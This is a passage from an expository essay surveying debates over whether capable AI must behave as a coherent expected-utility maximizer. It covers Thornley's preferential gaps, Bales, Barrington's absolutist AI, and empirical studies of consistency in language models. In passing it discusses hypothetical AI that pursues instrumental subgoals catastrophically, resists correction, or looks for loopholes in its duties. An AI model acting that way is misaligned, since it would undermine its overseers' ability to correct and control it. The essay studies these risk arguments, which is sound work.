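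Ngo replied that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be coherent. Grace needs preferences that are separate from behaviour, yet in a footnote she defines a preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes. Ngo compared utility to "health points" in a computer game. Health points clearly have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn little about livers. Someone objected that theorems showing doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that they would be useful for that purpose, but not for designing the liver. He thinks people make the same mistake when they use utilities to reason about AI design. This is a good reason not to treat Grace's pressure as a measurable quantity. It doesn't show that the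 pressure is absent, and the gym example is easy to understand without a theory of preferences.

Shah accepted more of Grace's argument. He thinks it works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. He had objected to an earlier step, the inference from being intelligent to caring about anything. He doubted that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cared about things, or that a superintelligent expert system would. Grace proposed distinguishing weak goals from strong ones, and the two then largely agreed that coherence may push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones but doesn't give goals to an agent that has none. In her later summary for AI Impacts, Grace likewise finds some pressure towards goal-directedness "given some minimal initial level" of it.

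This is a substantial result for the defence, though it is weaker than the one Yudkowsky wanted. Its starting condition is also more plausible for agents that developers train by reinforcement learning to complete tasks than it was for GPT-3.

### Yudkowsky's defence in 2021

Yudkowsky gave his own defence in September 2021, in online conversations with Ngo. He often spoke there of "consequentialism" (selecting actions for what they lead to) rather than expected utility. On 8 September he said that he had tried to explain the idea in his essay on coherent decisions, but that it "has not sufficed to teach them". He said people learned the formalism and then proposed to build an agent that was good at optimizing but didn't use explicit expected utilities. He compared them to inventors who think their engine can ignore thermodynamics because it isn't the Carnot engine in the textbook.

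He also made the point less formally. A human can get food in very different environments, so something inside the human must in effect be searching for movements that end in food, whatever else it does and whether or not the human thinks in those terms.

Three days earlier, Ngo had suggested that a mind might just as naturally have a goal like obedience. Yudkowsky asked why, then, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rulebook that worked as well as an agent with that goal would need a vast number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo agreed, and said he had meant only that high-level goals could be rule-like.

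The argument about rulebooks is a more direct reply to Shah than anything in the 2016 talk. One can describe a competent agent by listing what it would do in every possible history, as Shah's construction does, but the list would be enormous, while the goal might fit in a sentence. Like Fernandez's condition about the shortest program, this is a reason to take some utility functions more seriously than others, and it rests on the agent's success in varied circumstances rather than on a coherence theorem. Yudkowsky also allowed for exceptions. He thought it plausible that people could build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't "agentic", and said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little.

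On 14 September Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme, saying that evolution shaped humans to survive on the savanna and "they also go to the moon!" He also predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to possible courses of events, and to divide its limited resources roughly by multiplying these weights together.

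Ngo wanted a prediction that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are so basic that people take them for common sense. For example, it predicts that people want some things more than others and do what they expect will get them. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex and gets no credit because everyone knew it already. There are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and he thought we should reason from them as well as we can. Ngo said that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already knew, and that new predictions are the best protection against this.

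Ngo's argument seems stronger here. The predictions Yudkowsky lists are true of humans even though humans choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, so these predictions can't distinguish expected utility from a looser account of wanting and expecting.

Wentworth later offered the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into substance B without using energy, and can turn B back into A by using one unit of energy. Let a, b and e be the values to the cell of A, B and that unit of energy. An efficient cell would run the first reaction only if b ≥ a, and the second only if a ≥ b + e. If it ran both at once, then a ≥ b + e ≥ a + e, so e would have to be zero or less. Since energy is valuable to a bacterium, the theory predicts that the cell will suppress one of the reactions. Wentworth knew of no experiments on this. If a cell did run both, he would look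 for a hidden benefit, and if there was none, he would count that as strong evidence against the theory.

Ngo called this a very useful example. It also shows that a system can be highly coherent without being dangerous, because a bacterium could manage its chemistry with perfect efficiency and never plan anything. Wentworth treats coherence and consequentialism as separate properties, though he expects consequentialism to tend to produce coherence.

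### Future states and present actions

Later exchanges on the forum LessWrong, in 2024 and 2025, concerned what an agent's preferences are about. One defender of the coherence argument said that it assumes goals about the future, which may cover many moments or long stretches of time. The defender said the argument begins to fail if the agent cares more about its own immediate actions than about their results. The defender expected goals about the future to matter in AI because people build agents when they know what outcome they want better than they know how to get it. Yudkowsky had recently made a related point in an online thread. He argued that if a mind has many separate wants, at least one will probably involve enough of the world that a little more energy always helps satisfy it.

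A critic answered that strong preferences about actions are common. Many people won't lie even when lying would serve their goals and they are sure they won't be caught. The critic expected AI to have similar preferences, since an agent that will do anything for its goal has trouble getting others to cooperate. The defender granted that such preferences weaken the argument that a coherent AI must resist correction, but thought they would help only if they were stable and developers had a lot of control over them.

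People also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant. One defender reread the essay and found that Yudkowsky usually states what an agent cares about before calling it incoherent. The hospital administrator, for instance, cares only about the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also says that valuing the feeling of certainty, which leads people to take the sure million in the Allais paradox, is not "mathematically improper", only unwise when the stakes are high. On this reading, we first infer from an AI's usefulness across many tasks that it has goals about the world, and only then use coherence to justify describing it with probabilities and utilities. The defender admitted to having thought for a year or two that the Arbital pages proved more about AI risk than they do.

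Another defender said that coherence arguments establish only how an agent behaves, and that a further step is needed to show how it thinks. As far as they knew, nobody had explained that step well. Shah said something similar in 2018.

### The exchange under Garfinkel's post

In June 2022, commenters on *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* also discussed coherence arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went through Garfinkel's examples one by one and called coherence arguments "one of the central valid arguments in favor of AI Risk". Habryka said that their core is competition and economic efficiency, with wasteful agents losing to less wasteful ones. The VNM theorem plays some part but can't make the case alone, and Habryka thought Shah and Ngo had shown this. But after looking into the question for more than five hours, Habryka had not found Yudkowsky or anyone else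 at MIRI claiming that the theorem could make the case alone.

Habryka therefore accepted Shah's objection but denied that it applied to Yudkowsky. The appeal to competition relies on a version of the pressure Grace describes, and it has the same limit. Competition puts an agent at a disadvantage if it wastes what it needs to survive or to sell its services, but this doesn't show whether the agent has goals beyond its task.

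Shah then explained that he rejects the argument that because an AI is intelligent, it will be more coherent than we are, so it will look to us like a utility maximizer, and so it will have convergent instrumental subgoals that lead to catastrophe. As far as he knew, everyone who had spent about an hour on his post agreed with him in rejecting it.

He was more sympathetic to a different argument, in which coherence arguments show that the task of achieving things can typically be split into having beliefs about the world and having goals. People will build AIs to achieve things, so these AIs will probably work by having separate beliefs and goals. If the goals are bad, convergent instrumental subgoals make the AI deadly.

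Here the goals come from what people want AI for, which Shah had already considered the best reason to expect goal-directed systems. Coherence adds the idea that goals and beliefs can be separated, as in the expected utility formula, where one can change the utilities without changing the probabilities. This is suggestive, but even if we can separate them in a mathematical description of an agent, that doesn't guarantee they are physically separate inside it, so "probably" is the right word.

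Shah thought that the 2016 talk would lead most listeners to the argument he rejects, and said that similar rhetoric had once convinced him of it. But he also thought the speaker might have had the better argument in mind, compressed it, and not noticed that listeners would hear the other one. He wasn't sure whether this affected Garfinkel's conclusion. He mainly wanted people to stop telling him that he thought utility functions were fake.

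Garfinkel added a link to Shah's comment in the post. In a list of things he would do differently, he wrote that he would add caveats to the coherence example "or simply leave it out". He had not considered a more favourable interpretation of Yudkowsky's use of the argument until he read the comments by Shah and Habryka. He didn't know whether this interpretation was correct, or whether it would completely undermine the example.

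Garfinkel's concession was about Yudkowsky, and he did not withdraw his view that Shah's objection is correct. He also stood by his claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, citing nanotechnology in its defence.

Yudkowsky had complained to Ngo about the kind of inference Garfinkel drew from the 2016 talk. He said that when someone gets stuck on a point and he has to argue for it at length, people often mistake that point for the centre of his view. This makes the order of topics in the talk weaker evidence than Garfinkel supposed. The charge of overconfidence could still hold in another form, since Shah said that even the argument he finds more plausible convinces him much less than it seems to convince Yudkowsky.

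## Whether capable systems become coherent in the first place

Shah denied that an expected utility maximizer must have goals, but accepted an earlier step in Yudkowsky's argument, that a highly capable AI will look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Two philosophers challenged that step. Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the mathematics people cite for it does not support it. Adam Bales argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that even a very capable AI may have preferences that someone could exploit. Researchers have since measured how consistent language models are, although they have not all measured the same thing.

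### The gap at completeness

Thornley defines a "coherence theorem" as a theorem showing that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He goes through the results people usually cite and finds that none fits this definition.

The VNM theorem connects four axioms to a utility function without involving dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. "Dutch book" arguments involve guaranteed losses, like Yudkowsky's bet with the apples, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relied, comes closest because it concerns dominated strategies. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without complete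 preferences will lose anything.

Defenders could try to justify completeness with a money pump. Thornley replies that money pumps are not theorems, because they need assumptions about how the agent will behave, and he thinks the assumption behind the pump for completeness is probably false. A lot depends on this axiom, because the money-pump arguments for the other three axioms in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book all assume completeness.

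Completeness requires more than that an agent do something when it has two options. There are two ways to lack a preference, and we can tell them apart by improving one option slightly. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot will make them prefer it. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap.

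The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because having no preference would require u(A+) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A). A+ and A would then have the same utility, but the agent prefers A+.

Now suppose that the agent holds A+. A trader offers B in exchange and then, if the agent accepts, offers A in exchange for B. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose the dollar:

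| Swap A+ for B? | Swap B for A? | Agent ends with | Worse than keeping A+? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | (no offer) | A+ | no |
| yes | no | B | no, the agent has no preference |
| yes | yes | A | yes, by a dollar |

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that swaps A+ for B has turned down A+. Since A is worse than A+, the rule forbids the agent from then swapping B for A, so it keeps B. It has given up nothing it wanted, because it never preferred A to B. The agent still has a preferential gap, so it isn't an expected utility maximizer, but this trader can't exploit it.

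He also argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it gives up X for a choice between Y and Z. The rule would force it to act against its preferences if it forbade Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which the agent likes less than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

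Wentworth had earlier proposed the simpler rule of trading only for something you strictly prefer. That rule also saves the dollar here, but it can cost the agent a dollar elsewhere. If the agent starts with A and could swap it for B and then B for A+, it will refuse the first swap and never get A+.

Thornley amended his rule after a commenter described an agent that turns down one gamble for a better one and then has bad luck. The original rule would stop the agent from going back to a slightly worse version of the first gamble, even if that were now its best option. Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only while the agent has learned nothing new about how its gambles will turn out.

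### Replies to Thornley

Many commenters objected to Thornley's definition. Habryka said that the theorems Thornley cites are obviously about coherence, and that one could write a post titled "there are no voting impossibility theorems" by defining the term narrowly enough. Another commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour can be viewed as having some kind of coherence. Thornley replied that people could use the name however they liked, but that on any definition, either there are no coherence theorems or they can't support the argument about AI. Shah agreed with Thornley about what the theorems prove but found the definition odd. He thought the objection to completeness was essentially his own older point that no theorem shows an AI must have preferences.

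The dispute over the name seems less important than whether capable agents will have preferential gaps. Habryka found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Someone suggested a system for which complete preferences would take too much computation, one that copies the gaps in human values, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

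Yudkowsky offered his own money pump. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete the pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He said that this argument, together with Wald's theorem and a money pump for transitivity, gives at least one coherence theorem. But the trader in the example above got the dollar this way, and Thornley's rule prevents it. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that can't be viewed as a maximizer and isn't dominated. He compared what Thornley had offered to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that an agent could be as powerful as you like and still have a gap between A and B. Given his assumptions, this refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build such an agent.

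Charlie Steiner made what may be the best objection, that an agent following Thornley's rule will look coherent from outside. It remembers its choices and sticks to them, so after enough choices it will appear to have complete preferences. Thornley partly agreed. Once the agent has chosen the egg over the album, it must also refuse to swap the egg for a damaged album. But it may still have no preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar. Its preferences would become complete only after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, which could take a very long time or never happen.

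Another commenter went further, saying that decision theory concerns only behaviour, so an agent that makes up its mind as it goes along already has complete preferences. Thornley replied that we can't predict anything from behaviour alone, since whether a circle of trades wastes money depends on what the agent cares about, as it did for the traveller. So coherence arguments already depend on an assumption about what the agent cares about, and once we make one, we can observe preferential gaps from outside.

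Thornley partly conceded an objection about transitivity. A commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, which it could have had for free. Thornley said that an agent that knew the trades in advance would avoid this, but he had become less sure that we should assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI will do. His argument about completeness relies on the same assumption. But he pointed out that unforeseen trades can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off.

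### Whether capable AI would avoid exploitation

Bales identifies three premises in the argument that advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximizer, and rejects them all. The first, which he calls "exploitability", is that anyone who violates a VNM axiom is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

Bales finds no such series for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might like A best, B next and C least, but never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same amount to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. This looks strange, but the agent is buying something it wants, and it isn't certain to end up worse off. An AI might behave this way if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Bales thinks we could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.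 Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model an AI's behaviour.

Bales's second premise, "avoidance", is that advanced AI won't be exploitable. In its favour, developers will work hard to make AI competent, less competent systems will lose out, and AI will help to improve its successors. Bales agrees that this will probably make AI less exploitable than it would otherwise be, but not immune to exploitation.

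He gives the example of a company board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have transitive preferences, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because this flaw rarely does them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

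The benefits of immunity are also smaller than they seem. A flaw does no harm if nobody finds it or nobody can exploit it. Satisfying the axioms also would not protect an AI from someone who lies to it, threatens it or trades against it with better knowledge of the stock market.

Becoming immune, however, takes effort that could go into making the AI better at something else, and following expected utility theory exactly can require an impossible amount of computation. An AI may even have a reason not to give its successor consistent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor differs only in preferring A to C. The successor will pay to trade C for A, which is worse by the original AI's preferences.

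These are reasons to doubt that AI will be perfectly coherent, but Arbital's prediction was only that humans won't be able to name an AI's harmful incoherences in advance. Bales acknowledges that the argument he criticizes is less nuanced than Yudkowsky's views. Bales's own weaker version is that AI will come under pressure to approximate an agent nobody can exploit, especially in situations it is likely to meet. This pressure is close to the force Grace described, and Bales likewise doesn't know how strong it would be.

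The third premise Bales considers, "informativeness", is that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects it for Shah's reason, that any behaviour fits some utility function. To make predictions, we would first have to narrow down the utility functions an AI might have, for example by studying current training methods or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple ones. Bales notes that this knowledge of the AI's goals may then be more useful than the expected utility model itself.

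### An AI with absolute prohibitions

In *Absolutist AI*, Mitchell Barrington (2023) describes an AI designed not to maximize expected value. It would have absolute prohibitions, such as one against killing, that no amount of benefit could outweigh. Since almost any act carries a tiny risk of killing someone, the AI would round small expected violations down to zero before comparing benefits.

Barrington imagines Ronnie aiming a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the bullet is in chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie wouldn't pull the trigger if he knew the bullet was in chamber 1, because killing is forbidden. He also wouldn't pull it if he knew the bullet was elsewhere, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. But he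 doesn't know, and Barrington assumes that a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, so Ronnie pulls the trigger to prevent the other deaths. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence: if you should do the same thing whether or not some fact is true, you should do it without knowing which.

Barrington thinks training would not remove such a prohibition if developers reward the AI for more than good outcomes. They could punish it for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. Or they could pair a reward-maximizing system with another that vetoes forbidden risks. In both cases, the AI would not get more reward by giving up the prohibition, so training would not push it to maximize expected value.

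This shows that the direction of the pressure depends on what developers reward, but not that the pressure disappears, since the AI is still learning to maximize a reward that now includes the penalty. Barrington expects the AI to look for loopholes in its duties, so developers would have to specify those duties precisely and succeed in training the AI to follow them.

### Consistent preferences in language models

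The best-known evidence that capability brings coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and tested how well a single utility scale could account for the choices. As *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) explains, they argued that as models get larger, coherent utilities emerge and become more similar across model families. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as worth one Japanese life.

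Their method allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and an amount of noise σ, and

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal utilities should each win half the time. If the gap between their utilities equals the combined noise in the denominator, the better one should win about 84% of the time. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the main finding was that these fitted utilities match the choices of larger models more closely.

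*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers fitted utilities for each model in four areas, then used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, ranging from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and area. The models also passed checks for transitivity. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, averaged 93.6%, so a model no longer needs to be large to be this consistent.

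This measures whether one ranking accounts for a model's choices between descriptions. It can't establish completeness, because the model has to pick something. If the model picks the egg half the time and the album half the time, the method gives them equal utilities, whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Thornley's test would add a dollar to one option and check whether the choice changes.

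A June 2026 rebuttal, *Incoherent Values?*, comes closer to doing this. It varied the statements given to models and checked for monotonicity, meaning that preferences should move steadily in one direction as a feature of the statement changes. It found current models "substantially less coherent than earlier work suggests" and recommended scepticism about "emergent values" until models pass these checks almost every time in every category of value. That is a high standard, which people might not meet either. The result is still compatible with a prediction rate of 94%, because choices between very different outcomes are easy to predict and models are most likely to be inconsistent when the variations are small.

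*LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment setting. If so, a utility function fitted in one setting may not describe the model in another.

Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show that a model pursues the outcomes it ranks highly. A program that sorts holiday destinations by price has complete and transitive rankings but doesn't pursue any of them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its subtitle is "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

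### Inconsistent errors

Bales mentioned a tentative reason for doubt, which is that more intelligent beings may be less consistent. Humans break the axioms of expected utility, while many animals roughly satisfy them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea on AI. They asked whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they are a "hot mess" that pursues none. The work came out of a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic.

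They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question has bias but no variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

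They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. One critic suggested another explanation: for many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering.

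As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

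Hägele and colleagues see this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a badly chosen goal its developers trained it to pursue.

A LessWrong user, RobertM, replied in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it could still be dangerous to anyone whose interests conflicted with its goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as very coherent. RobertM also thought the original presentation exaggerated the effect of size.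 For example, as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

The researchers accepted some of this. One of them said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that they had not studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt. They revised the paper to use the term "error-incoherence". Their finding about longer reasoning is stronger than the one about size, but it too concerns only the pattern of a model's mistakes. A chess program that loses ten games in ten different ways has inconsistent errors even though it was playing to win each time.
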